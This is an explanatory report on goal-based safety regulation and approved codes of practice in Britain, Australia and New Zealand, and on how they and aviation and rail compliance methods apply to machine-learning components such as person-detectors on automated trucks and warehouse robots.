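# Approved codes of practice and goal-based regulation for machine learning safety

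## Safety rules, safety goals and machine learning

Goal-based regulation sets the safety result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the method. An approved code of practice combines the two by keeping the goal in law and having a regulator approve a document that describes one way to meet it. Britain has regulated workplace safety this way since 1974. Regulators of aviation, rail and nuclear power use related approaches, as do several other countries.

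Machine learning derives a program's behaviour from data instead of having people write it by hand, which makes both safety rules and safety goals harder to apply. A regulator who wants to prescribe methods has few settled ones to choose from, and a firm that has to meet a goal may struggle to prove that it has.

### Three types of regulation

Two people from the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, and two from Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001). The paper uses the example of a cliff to explain the basic difference between a prescriptive rule and a goal. The rule is "You shall install a 1 meter high rail at the edge of the cliff", and the goal is "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff".

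Suppose a landowner is the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. Under the rule, the landowner only has to build the rail, and an inspector can check it with just a tape measure. Under the goal, the landowner may build a rail, plant a dense hedge or move the footpath inland, but must be able to explain why people will not fall, and the inspector has to judge that explanation.

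The choice between rules and goals also determines who decides what a requirement means, and when. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the British business ministry, compares a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive no faster than is prudent. The people who draft a speed limit decide in advance what safe driving means. A police officer then only has to measure speed, not judge whether 70 was safe in that day's fog. Under the duty of prudence, drivers decide at the wheel what the law requires, and the officer has to assess their judgement afterwards.

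Management-based regulation, a third type, requires a duty holder to analyse its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan. At the cliff, this might mean a duty to survey the path every year, record where people could fall, choose precautions and carry them out. The regulator checks that the plan is adequate and that the landowner follows it, without counting falls. Decker says this approach suits cases where the outcome is hard to measure and the regulated firms differ greatly. Governments have used it for food safety, mines and railways.

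Authors use different terms for these types of rules. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts legal commands by two features instead of by the common labels: whether they concern means or ends, and whether they address one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). A duty to install a particular type of valve is micro-means, while a duty to prevent releases of hazardous substances is macro-ends. Management-based regulation is macro-means, and the Academies point out that it is prescriptive in one respect, since a firm may not replace the required planning with another activity. They also list "goal-based regulation" as a common name for macro-means rules, whereas British regulators, like Penny and colleagues, generally use the term for requirements about results.

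Few real regimes are pure examples of any type. Decker found that goals usually come with guidelines and prescriptive rules with exceptions, so regimes are better described by how goal-based they are. British safety law is an example of a mixed regime.

### The Robens Report and the layers of British law

Until the 1970s, British law on safety at work consisted of separate statutes for mines, factories, offices, farms and other workplaces, each with its own detailed regulations. A committee under Lord Robens reviewed this law and reported in 1972. It counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. The committee concluded that there was too much law, that much of it was obsolete, and that its bulk encouraged employers and workers to treat safety as the inspectors' business. It recommended a single Act containing general duties, with fewer regulations and greater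 use of codes of practice.

Parliament adopted the main recommendations of the Robens Report in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Penny and colleagues name the report as one of two major drivers of British regulators' interest in safety goals, along with Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

The Act requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, and to protect other people its work may affect. There are four further layers beneath the Act. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, writes or drafts much of their content.

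| Layer | Who makes it | Does it bind the duty holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Yes |
| Regulations | Ministers, under powers in the Act | Yes |
| Approved code of practice | HSE, with a minister's consent | Other means are lawful, but the code has a special status in court |
| Guidance | HSE | No |
| Technical standard | Bodies such as the British Standards Institution | Not by itself |

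HSE describes British safety regulations as goal-setting wherever possible, with two exceptions. The law prescribes specific requirements for some higher-risk activities and substances. It also requires duty holders to get HSE's consent, a form of licence, before they begin some high-risk activities that cause wide public concern.

HSE works upwards through these layers when it considers a change. It proposes a new legal requirement only where it finds that guidance, a voluntary industry code or a British Standard could not adequately protect people. It consults publicly on an approved code, as it does on legislation, which reflects the code's position between binding law and advice.

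### What "reasonably practicable" means

The general duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", because removing every risk would be impossible. The accepted meaning of that phrase comes from a court case about a coal mine.

In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a civil claim that followed an underground rock fall. As CASCAIDr's note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage miners used to get to and from their work. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable.

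Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escaped liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The comparison thus favours safety from the start. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. Under the British test, a duty holder must still take the measure unless the cost is grossly greater than the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* offers two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the term that risk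 specialists prefer. HSE treats the two phrases as the same test.)

Most real decisions fall somewhere between. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio. A duty holder may decline a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor,

where the benefit is the money value of the harm that the measure would prevent. HSE sets no single disproportion factor. It starts at 1 and rises with the size of the risk.

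The checklist uses the example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left. An explosion there would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Using values from 2003, including £1,336,800 for each death prevented, HSE put the total harm at about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over the life of the plant. Multiplying the harm by that chance gives £9,283 as the benefit of eliminating the risk.

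HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. If a shutdown system that eliminated the risk cost £60,000, more than six times the benefit, the company would still have to install it unless it could justify a lower factor. The company could refuse if the system cost £500,000.

HSE warns that some inputs to the calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, in which case a narrow result is weak evidence. It also does not accept a calculation as a reason to depart from established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. In most cases inspectors do no calculation and compare a firm's precautions with that practice. For a new technology with no relevant practice of its own, HSE expects the duty holder to follow existing practice as far as it applies, ask what more could reduce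 the risk, and then weigh each further measure from first principles. Many uses of machine learning fall into this category, and the duty holder then needs a figure for how often the technology will fail.

Later judgments applied the test to the 1974 Act. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, reported in 1990, Lord Jauncey confirmed that a court must weigh the likelihood of a risk against the means and cost of eliminating it. *R v Chargot Ltd*, a 2008 House of Lords decision, shows how strict a goal-based duty can be. According to a note on the case by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (2008), prosecutors need only prove that the defendant did not achieve the result the Act describes, without identifying a particular precaution the defendant should have taken. The defendant must then show that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

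The "gross disproportion" part of the test has critics. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act. The article also reports that Lord Mance criticised the formula in *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about hearing loss in the textile industry. His remarks concerned older factory legislation, and HSE still applies the formula.

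### How an ML component differs from written software

In conventional software, engineers specify what a program must do and programmers write instructions to match. A reviewer can follow a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and trace a fault back the same way.

An ML component is a part of a system whose behaviour is learned from data. For example, an automated truck in a port might have a camera and an ML component that detects people. To build this component, developers collect many images and have people mark where a person appears in each. A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical values inside a model until its outputs closely match the markings. This is called supervised learning. Developers can also train a model on unmarked data, or train it to maximise a numerical reward for reaching a stated goal.

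Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They train the model on the first, check its progress on the second, which is often a sample of the training data, and make the final assessment on the third. They keep the test data independent because results on images the model has already processed would hide overfitting, a fault in which a model reproduces familiar examples but fails on new ones.

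Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why this process disrupts the usual ways of assuring software. One reason is that nobody can write a complete specification, such as one that states what should count as a person in every possible image. Adelard remarks that if somebody could, an engineer could probably build the function without AI. Developers therefore state a broad requirement, such as identifying humans in an image, and the training data serves as the detailed specification. If hardly any of the training images show people crouching behind a container, the specification has a gap that no document records.

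Machine learning models are also harder to repair than ordinary code. A programmer can change a faulty line and retest the parts that depend on it. Developers who find that their detector misses crouching people have to change the data or the model and usually train it again, which can alter its behaviour on every other image. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove all errors from such a component. It recommends treating failures as if they occurred at random, although in principle the same input to a fixed model fails for the same reason each time.

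That leaves tests on samples as the main evidence. There are far too many possible camera images to test them all. A model that succeeds on two similar images may still fail on one between them, because small changes in the input can change the output abruptly. Adelard doubts that testing alone could give enough confidence for a nuclear application.

All of this applies to models that developers train once and then do not change. Some systems continue to learn while in use, and for these a firm would have to show that every possible later change was safe. Adelard expects this to be infeasible in most cases.

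### Sorting four requirements for machine learning

A regulator could write many different requirements for the truck in the port. Four examples show how the three types of regulation apply to machine learning, and where the distinctions between them become unclear.

"Use a separate test set" is a prescriptive rule. It requires a specific measure, and an inspector can check the records to see whether the developers took it. A firm developing a self-driving truck would be in breach if it had no separate test set, even if it checked its model another way, such as a long trial with a safety driver on board. It would comply if its test set were made up entirely of daylight images, even if the truck worked at night.

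"Do not injure pedestrians" is a goal. It specifies an outcome and lets the duty holder decide how to achieve it, including whether to use machine learning at all. The National Academies would class it as macro-ends, together with the general duty in American law to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. As worded, it is also absolute. HSE notes that some European countries write safety duties in absolute terms and leave their courts to apply them flexibly, while British legislation makes the duties themselves flexible by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". Either way, the goal gives the truck's operator very little guidance on how many test images are enough.

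The rule "Keep a data management plan" is management-based if the plan requires the firm to do some analysis. The developers would have to work out how their data could be wrong or unrepresentative, decide how to respond and then do so. Decker notes that duties of this type range from simply requiring a plan to setting detailed criteria and requiring the regulator's approval. If the regulator supplies a list of headings and inspectors check only that the document exists, the requirement becomes a prescriptive rule about paperwork.

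"Detect 99.9% of people on benchmark X" is the hardest to classify. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test examples and a scoring method. For the detector's designer, the requirement is a goal, because it leaves open which model to use, how to train it and on what data. The National Academies would call it a micro-ends requirement and compare it with a duty to show that everyone can leave a building within a set time.

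Someone who doubts the benchmark will see the requirement as prescriptive, because it fixes how safety is measured. Suppose benchmark X contains 10,000 people, of whom 20 use wheelchairs. A detector can miss ten people and still meet the requirement, even if those ten are half of the wheelchair users in the benchmark.

For a score of 9,990 out of 10,000, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 99.82% to 99.95%. This interval applies to the truck only if the people it meets resemble a random sample of the population that supplied the benchmark, and people in a port at night in the rain may look very different. The score also doesn't directly measure harm. At a detection rate of 99.9%, a truck that encounters 200 people a day would miss one about every five days, unless later camera images or a second sensor made up for the error. An engineer who believed that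 trials in the port gave better evidence could not submit them instead of the score.

The ambiguity arises because requirements form a hierarchy. Penny and colleagues observe that a regulator can set goals at any level, from the whole system down to its parts, as long as each goal is clearly linked to the one above. The truck must not injure people, so it must stop in time. This requires its detector to find them, so the detector must perform well in tests. Each requirement is a way of meeting the previous one and also a goal that the next one serves. Even the requirement for a one-metre rail lets the landowner choose between timber and steel.

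The law may let a duty holder use an alternative to the benchmark if it can show that people will be just as safe. This depends partly on whether the regulator puts the requirement in regulations or in an approved code. If the 99.9% score were in regulations, every firm would have to meet it, however good its reasons for distrusting benchmark X. An approved code would make the score one accepted way of meeting a goal that remained in the legislation.

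### HSE's position in 2026

Britain has no separate safety statute for AI at work, and HSE considers that existing law already applies. HSE issued its statement on the subject in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and has since added a programme of work for 2026/27. HSE reasons that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, because the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. The operator of the automated truck owes its workers the same duty as it would if a person were driving.

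An employer must carry out a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, and must reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE includes cyber security threats among these risks. It also oversees the market for workplace machinery, so it regulates the use of AI in the design, manufacture and supply of that machinery.

Ministers have taken a similar line about AI in general. The law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *AI regulation in the UK* quotes Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, telling Parliament in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and that how it is regulated depends on its context. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), however, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused". It said that no single body co-ordinates the regulators and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability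 on to the organisations that use their systems.

The committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its findings do not refute HSE's claim about physical safety at work. Its point about developers is still relevant to physical safety. HSE's central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. The port operator creates a risk by running the truck, but the company that trained the detector may be the only one that knows what was in the training data.

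HSE's claim is also about coverage, and a duty can cover a technology without specifying how to comply. HSE says it wants AI risk to stop being novel and be managed like any other risk as benchmarks develop. In 2026/27 it plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. Osborne Clarke's *Health and safety* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that HSE will also develop its first joint guidance with industry on collaborative robots. Guidance is not legally binding, and HSE's programme for the year includes no approved code of practice for AI.

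## What an approved code of practice does in law

An approved code for AI would not need a new Act of Parliament. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* already allows HSE to approve codes that give practical guidance on the Act's general duties, or on regulations made under it. Section 17 sets out how a criminal court should proceed when the accused did not follow the relevant code. Australia and New Zealand also have approved codes, but with different legal effects.

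### How HSE approves a code

HSE can write a code itself or approve one that another organisation has written. It can also approve part of a document. If an industry group published a long manual on mobile robots with one good chapter on testing person-detectors, HSE could approve that chapter alone.

Before approving a code, HSE must consult any government department or other body it considers appropriate, and any that the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, has directed it to consult. It then needs the Secretary of State's consent. After approving the code, HSE issues a written notice that identifies the code, gives the date approval takes effect and lists the legal provisions the code covers. A prosecutor can use section 17 only for those provisions, and only if the code was already approved at the time of the alleged offence.

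### How a court uses a code

Under section 17, failing to follow a code does not by itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. The prosecutor has to charge a breach of the Act or of regulations. If an approved code covers the provision in question, the case then proceeds as follows:

1. The court admits as evidence any part of the code that it considers relevant to the alleged breach.
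2. The prosecutor proves that the accused did not follow that part at the time.
3. The court treats the matter which that part of the code deals with as proved, unless it is satisfied that the accused met the legal requirement on that matter in another way.

At the third step, the burden of proof is on the accused. According to HSE's enforcement guide *Proving the offence*, the accused needs to show only that compliance was more likely than not. The prosecutor must prove the rest of the case beyond reasonable doubt.

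In the guide's summary, a court will treat failure to follow a code as proof that the accused broke the law. The Act is narrower, because the court presumes only the matter covered by the part of the code that was not followed. Suppose regulations required an employer to assess a risk and train its staff. If the employer ignored the code's advice on training, the court would not presume from this that it had assessed the risk badly.

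Section 17 is the same as it was in 1974, except that the original text referred to the Health and Safety Commission, whose role in approving codes passed to HSE in 2008.

### The separate burden in section 40

Section 40 of the Act also helps prosecutors, whether or not there is a relevant code. It requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, a rule the House of Lords applied in *R v Chargot Ltd*. Lawyers call this a reverse burden because the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case.

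Some reverse burdens only require the accused to produce enough evidence to raise an issue, which the prosecutor must then disprove. Section 40 imposes a heavier burden, as the accused has to persuade the court. In *R v Davies* in 2002, the Court of Appeal held that this burden was justified, necessary and proportionate. But in *R v Keogh* in 2007, the same court read the reverse burdens in the Official Secrets Act as the lighter kind, to protect the right to a fair trial.

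Sections 17 and 40 can both apply to the same case. In a case under the general duties, section 40 already requires the employer to justify its conduct, so a code adds little to the prosecutor's formal advantage.

Section 17 makes more difference when a duty does not contain the words "reasonably practicable". For example, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Without an approved code, the prosecutor must prove that the assessment was inadequate. If a code exists and the employer ignored its advice on that point, the employer must show that the assessment was adequate.

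A code is still useful as evidence in section 40 cases. HSE advises prosecutors to show what more the accused could reasonably have done. The law does not require this, but prosecutors may lose the chance to do it once they have closed their case. An approved code is an obvious source of measures the accused could have taken.

### Guidance and voluntary codes

HSE also publishes much ordinary guidance. According to the standard wording in HSE (2024), a firm that follows guidance "will normally be doing enough" to comply with the law. For an approved code, HSE drops the word "normally" but limits the assurance to the specific matters on which the code gives advice. Inspectors may refer to guidance, but departing from it does not require a firm to prove anything.

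Section 17 covers only people who depart from a code, and it does not contain HSE's assurance about codes. British law therefore gives no statutory immunity to a firm that follows a code, although HSE would find it awkward to prosecute a firm for taking its advice.

Many government documents have "code of practice" in their titles but were not approved under section 16. One is the British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in 2025. A court might treat such a document as evidence of what a competent firm should have known, but section 17 does not apply when a firm ignores it.

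### Four legal effects

Most Australian states and territories have adopted a nationally drafted model safety law. Under this law, a court may admit an approved code as evidence of whether someone complied with a duty (Queensland Parliament, 2023). The court may also treat the code as evidence of what was known about a hazard and how to control it, and rely on it when deciding what was reasonably practicable. The prosecutor still has to prove the breach.

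In 2018 Queensland added a stronger rule, section 26A of its Act, which requires a business to follow an approved code or manage the risk in another way that gives an equal or higher standard of safety. The rule revived an approach Queensland had used before it adopted the model law.

New South Wales brought in its own section 26A on 1 July 2026. Aaron says in *What changes when NSW WHS s26A takes effect on 1 July 2026*, a commercial guide for businesses, that a code there now "sets out a duty in its own right". Regulators and courts can treat a departure from the code as a breach unless the business shows that its own method was at least as good.

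The British rule and section 26A both allow alternatives to the code, but a British firm has to show that it met the law, while a firm in Queensland or New South Wales has to match the code. If a code goes beyond what the law requires, a British firm can lawfully do less than the code.

Under New Zealand's 2026 reform, a duty holder that follows an approved code for a risk has legally met its duty for that risk. This safe harbour puts no new burden on duty holders that do not follow the code. The European Union gives certain technical standards a similar but weaker effect.

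| Legal effect | Where it applies | If the duty holder departs from the code | If the duty holder follows the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Australian model law | The prosecutor must prove the breach, and can use the code as evidence | The code is evidence in the duty holder's favour |
| Presumption | Great Britain | The duty holder must show that it met the law in another way | HSE says this is enough, but the Act does not guarantee it |
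| Comply-or-equivalent duty | Queensland and New South Wales | The duty holder is in breach unless its method was at least as safe | The duty holder meets section 26A, but its general duties remain |
| Safe harbour | New Zealand | The prosecutor must prove the breach, and can use the code as evidence | The law treats the duty holder as having complied |

### Why New Zealand and New South Wales changed their rules

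Under New Zealand's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015*, as in Britain, many duties depend on what is reasonably practicable. Brooke van Velden, the minister responsible for the reform, said in a New Zealand Government announcement that "many people don't know what 'reasonably practicable' actually looks like". The safe harbour was meant to reassure them that following a code is enough.

The explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* says that regulators had developed relatively few codes since the 2015 Act came into force, and that most existing codes dated from an earlier Act of 1992. The reform therefore lets unions, employers' organisations and anyone else draft a code. The regulator reviews the draft and may recommend it to the minister, who decides whether to approve it.

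A parliamentary committee tightened the regulator's review of outside drafts. Site Safe's *Summary of the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill Select Committee Report* explains that the regulator must check that such a draft is technically accurate, is consistent with the duty it covers and complies with other legislation. The regulator may amend the draft only on these grounds.

Most older codes do not get the new status, because they were not written with a safe harbour in mind. They remain evidence until the minister reapproves them. The exceptions are a 2024 code on loading and unloading cargo at ports and a 2025 code on forestry.

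Sources disagree about when the safe harbour begins. The committee wanted most of the reform to start on 1 November 2026, but it wanted the court provisions on codes to start the day after Royal Assent, which formally makes a bill law. Laxon's *Health And Safety At Work Amendment Bill Select Committee Update* describes the same split. The main date later moved to 1 April 2027, after the general election.

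The law firm Simpson Grierson says the early start for codes survived this change, so the port and forestry codes gained their new status on 10 July 2026. WorkSafe, New Zealand's main workplace safety regulator, says the safe harbour takes effect on 1 April 2027, and New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) gives the same date, with no exception for codes. Simpson Grierson also gives 9 July as the date of assent, while New Zealand Parliament's page on the Bill (2026) gives 8 July. April 2027 is the more cautious assumption, and a port or forestry firm that wants to rely on the earlier date should first check the commencement section of the Amendment Act.

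Critics of the reform also objected to the new status of codes. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management listed this change among its five major concerns (NZISM, 2026), and the Tertiary Education Union argued that the changes to codes and other parts of the law would weaken prevention (TEU, 2026). Master Builders supported the reform, but its *RMBA Submission on Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* asked that codes support higher standards where these are reasonably practicable, and not become "a ceiling".

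That worry arises because, under a safe harbour, a firm that has done everything in the code has no legal reason to do more, even if a further precaution would be cheap.

Much of the wider opposition was about other changes. The trade union federation's statement, NZCTU (2026), focused on reduced protection in small businesses and on risks such as stress, fatigue and violence. NZISM's *Time to scrap the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026) called for repeal after the election and said the changes would produce both more harm and more red tape.

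The Act could be repealed. Labour promised to repeal it if elected to govern, and New Zealand First, which had supported the Bill with reservations, wants to revisit parts of the Act. The final election count left the ruling coalition without a majority. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, would need the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power.

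The change in New South Wales addresses a different weakness. When a code is only evidence, a business can ignore it and leave the regulator to prove that the business's approach was inadequate. Section 26A requires the business to measure its approach against the code from the start.

Australian codes were mostly written as advice, with "must" for existing legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. A duty to comply with them leaves businesses unsure which recommendations they can decline, and may turn the codes into rules in practice.

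### A warehouse robot under the four rules

In a hypothetical case where these differences matter, a warehouse owner uses a mobile robot with an ML component that detects people. The robot fails to detect a worker kneeling beside a shelf and injures her.

Suppose an approved code says that owners should test such robots in the warehouse where they will work. The robot must approach people 3,000 times and detect them every time, with the people in a range of postures and lighting. If those trials are independent and represent normal work, a perfect result gives 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than about 1 person in 1,000.

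The owner instead built a computer simulation of the warehouse and ran a million encounters, in which the detector missed 50 people, or 1 in 20,000. That looks much better than the code's standard, but the comparison is valid only if the detector responds to simulated people as it does to real ones. At the trial, experts disagree about whether it does, and the court finds their evidence evenly balanced.

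Under the Australian model law, that uncertainty helps the owner, because the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the owner failed to take a reasonably practicable precaution. The code is evidence that the industry knew about the risk and had a practical way to test for it. The owner can respond with its simulation results, and the court must acquit if it is left in reasonable doubt about whether the testing was adequate.

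In Britain the same uncertainty could lead to the owner's conviction. Suppose HSE charges the owner with failing to make a suitable and sufficient risk assessment, and the code is approved for that duty. The prosecutor should easily be able to prove that the owner did not carry out the 3,000 trials. The court then presumes that the assessment was inadequate on this point unless the owner shows that it was probably adequate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the presumption stands.

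HSE could instead charge the owner with breaching its general duty to employees. The prosecutor would have to prove that the owner had exposed the worker to a risk. Under section 40, the owner would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It might argue that the trials would have closed the warehouse for two months, at a cost grossly disproportionate to the risk.

In Queensland or New South Wales, section 26A would require the owner's simulation to have led to a standard of safety at least as high as the 3,000 trials in the code would have. On Aaron's reading, the owner must show this, so evenly balanced evidence would again count against it. Courts may still have to settle how the burden of proof is divided. The cost of closing the warehouse would not obviously help the owner, because section 26A requires an equal or higher standard and does not mention what is reasonably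 practicable.

In New Zealand, the owner would lose the safe harbour if it used its own method, but would face no other automatic penalty. The prosecutor would have to prove the breach and could use the code as evidence, much as under the Australian model law.

### When the code is wrong

Now suppose the owner carried out all 3,000 trials and the robot passed. The code listed the postures standing, walking and crouching, but nobody who drafted it thought of kneeling. The robot then hits the kneeling worker. The owner's records show that the robot had stopped just short of another kneeling worker a month earlier, and that nobody investigated.

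In Britain, section 17 would no longer help the prosecutor, because the owner followed the code. Section 40 would still apply to a charge under the general duty. The owner could cite the code as strong evidence of what was reasonably practicable. Employers who had relied on an official noise code made a similar argument in *Baker v Quantum*. HSE could reply that its assurance covers only matters on which the code gives advice, and that this code gave none about kneeling. The near miss would probably be the most damaging evidence, because the owner learned something from it that was not in the code.

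The Australian model law would allow the same arguments, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the owner should have done more. In Queensland and New South Wales, the owner would have satisfied section 26A. It could still be charged with breaching its general duty, but the prosecutor would again have to prove the breach.

New Zealand's rule could protect the owner completely. As introduced, the Bill said that a person who follows a code relating to a risk "must be taken to have complied" with the Act and regulations on that risk. WorkSafe says this rules out enforcement action on the matter. If the risk is a robot striking a person, the owner is protected from enforcement despite the near miss.

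A prosecutor could define the risk more narrowly and argue that the code did not cover people who kneel. The committee's amendments may matter because they replaced the Bill's phrase "risk or other matter" with wording about a risk or "set of circumstances". It is unclear how narrowly a court would define those circumstances.

A safe harbour therefore makes gaps in a code more serious. Gaps are likely in machine learning because nobody can list every situation in which a detector might fail. A code could reduce this problem by requiring owners to investigate near misses and retest the robot. An owner who ignored the earlier incident would then have departed from the code and lost its protection.

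### How codes change and end

When HSE revises a code, it must again consult, obtain the Secretary of State's consent and issue a notice. It must take the same steps to withdraw approval, and the notice must give the date approval ends.

These steps give firms warning of changes, but they also slow corrections. Suppose HSE approved an industry body's test method for person-detectors, and the body published an improved version a year later. The old version would keep its legal status until HSE approved the new one. Regulations can be more flexible, because the 1974 Act allows them to refer to an outside document, including its publisher's later revisions.

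The best-known code that HSE has withdrawn is L21, which covered the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations. These regulations contain the general duty to assess risks, so the code applied to almost every employer. In 2011, Professor Ragnar Löfstedt's independent review of safety law recommended that HSE review all its approved codes. After a consultation, HSE withdrew L21 in 2013 and directed employers to more up-to-date guidance.

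The regulations stayed in force, so employers still had to assess their risks. But for offences committed after the withdrawal, prosecutors could no longer use an employer's failure to follow L21 to ask the court to presume a breach. The change still matters because HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI under the same general duty, which now has guidance but no general approved code.

### Codes and new law on AI

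Britain, Australia and New Zealand appear to have no approved code of practice written specifically for AI. Western Australia's 2015 code on autonomous mining vehicles is probably the closest, although it was not written with machine learning in mind. In New Zealand, a port that used an automated truck would have to consider whether the cargo code covers the risk that the truck's detector misses a person. If it does not, following the code would give the port no safe harbour for that risk.

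New South Wales has legislated more directly, amending its safety law in 2026 to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way these systems allocate work does not endanger workers' health and safety. They must consider whether a system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets or surveillance, or discrimination. The law also provides for union officials with entry permits to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

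These provisions mainly cover software that manages people. The warehouse owner might breach them if a scheduling system set such a fast pace that workers ran across the robot's path. The general duties would still cover the accuracy of the person-detector. If New South Wales approved a code on either subject, section 26A would require businesses to follow it or meet a standard at least as high.

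## Comparable devices in aviation, rail and European product law

Britain's approved codes have legal force mainly after something has gone wrong, when a court has to decide whether a firm broke the law. Aviation, rail and European product law also give written methods legal effect, but mostly before an aircraft part, a railway change or a new product enters service. A firm that prefers its own method usually has to justify it at that stage.

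### Acceptable means of compliance in aviation

European Union aviation law is layered, much like British workplace law. The binding requirements are in a basic regulation from 2018 and in more detailed European Commission regulations. Below these, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding descriptions of how to meet the requirements. EASA drafts them, consults the industry through a notice of proposed amendment, and adopts the final text by a decision of its executive director.

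An airline that follows an acceptable means of compliance earns a presumption that it has met the requirement, and its national aviation authority has to accept this. If it prefers another method, it must apply to use an "alternative means of compliance":

1. The airline gives the authority a full description of its method and an assessment showing that the method meets the binding rule. EASA expects this to include a risk assessment showing that the method is as safe as EASA's own.
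2. The authority evaluates the method. The airline may not use it until the authority approves.
3. The authority informs EASA of any alternative it has approved.

A British employer can depart from an approved code without asking for permission. The aviation procedure is slower, but the airline knows before it flies whether the regulator accepts its alternative.

Much of the technical content comes from industry standards, which EASA can recognise as acceptable means of compliance. For airborne software, it recognises ED-12C (DO-178C in the United States). That standard relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which developers cannot do for an ML component. A manufacturer that wants to use one in an aircraft must therefore agree much of its method with EASA case by case.

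### EASA's proposals for AI and the ED-324 standard

EASA has started to write a general method. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness", along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The consultation lasted three months. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on AI that assists people or works with them in a team.

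EASA wrote the proposal in response to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it makes aviation rules.

The proposed framework is generic, so the designer of a particular cockpit system could not work out what to do from it alone. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would build the framework into the rules for each relevant area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A manufacturer that follows a draft does not gain a presumption of compliance.

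The industry standard has also taken longer than planned. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. They are writing a process for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report, published that June, still listed it as in development (EUROCAE, 2026).

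The first edition of ED-324 will also leave gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by maximising a reward. EUROCAE lists a separate paper on these gaps, with a target date of June 2027. Even after publication, the standard would carry no presumption until EASA recognised it.

### The Common Safety Method in rail

On the railways, a firm can choose a code that no regulator has approved. The Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment is a 2013 EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It applies when a railway company or supplier, called the proposer, plans a change that is significant for safety. The proposer decides whether a change is significant based on factors such as its novelty, its complexity and how bad the consequences of a failure could be.

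The proposer must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. An independent assessment body then checks the work and writes a report. The proposer can justify each risk by applying a code of practice, by comparing the system with an existing one (a "reference system"), or by estimating the risk explicitly. It can use different methods for different hazards.

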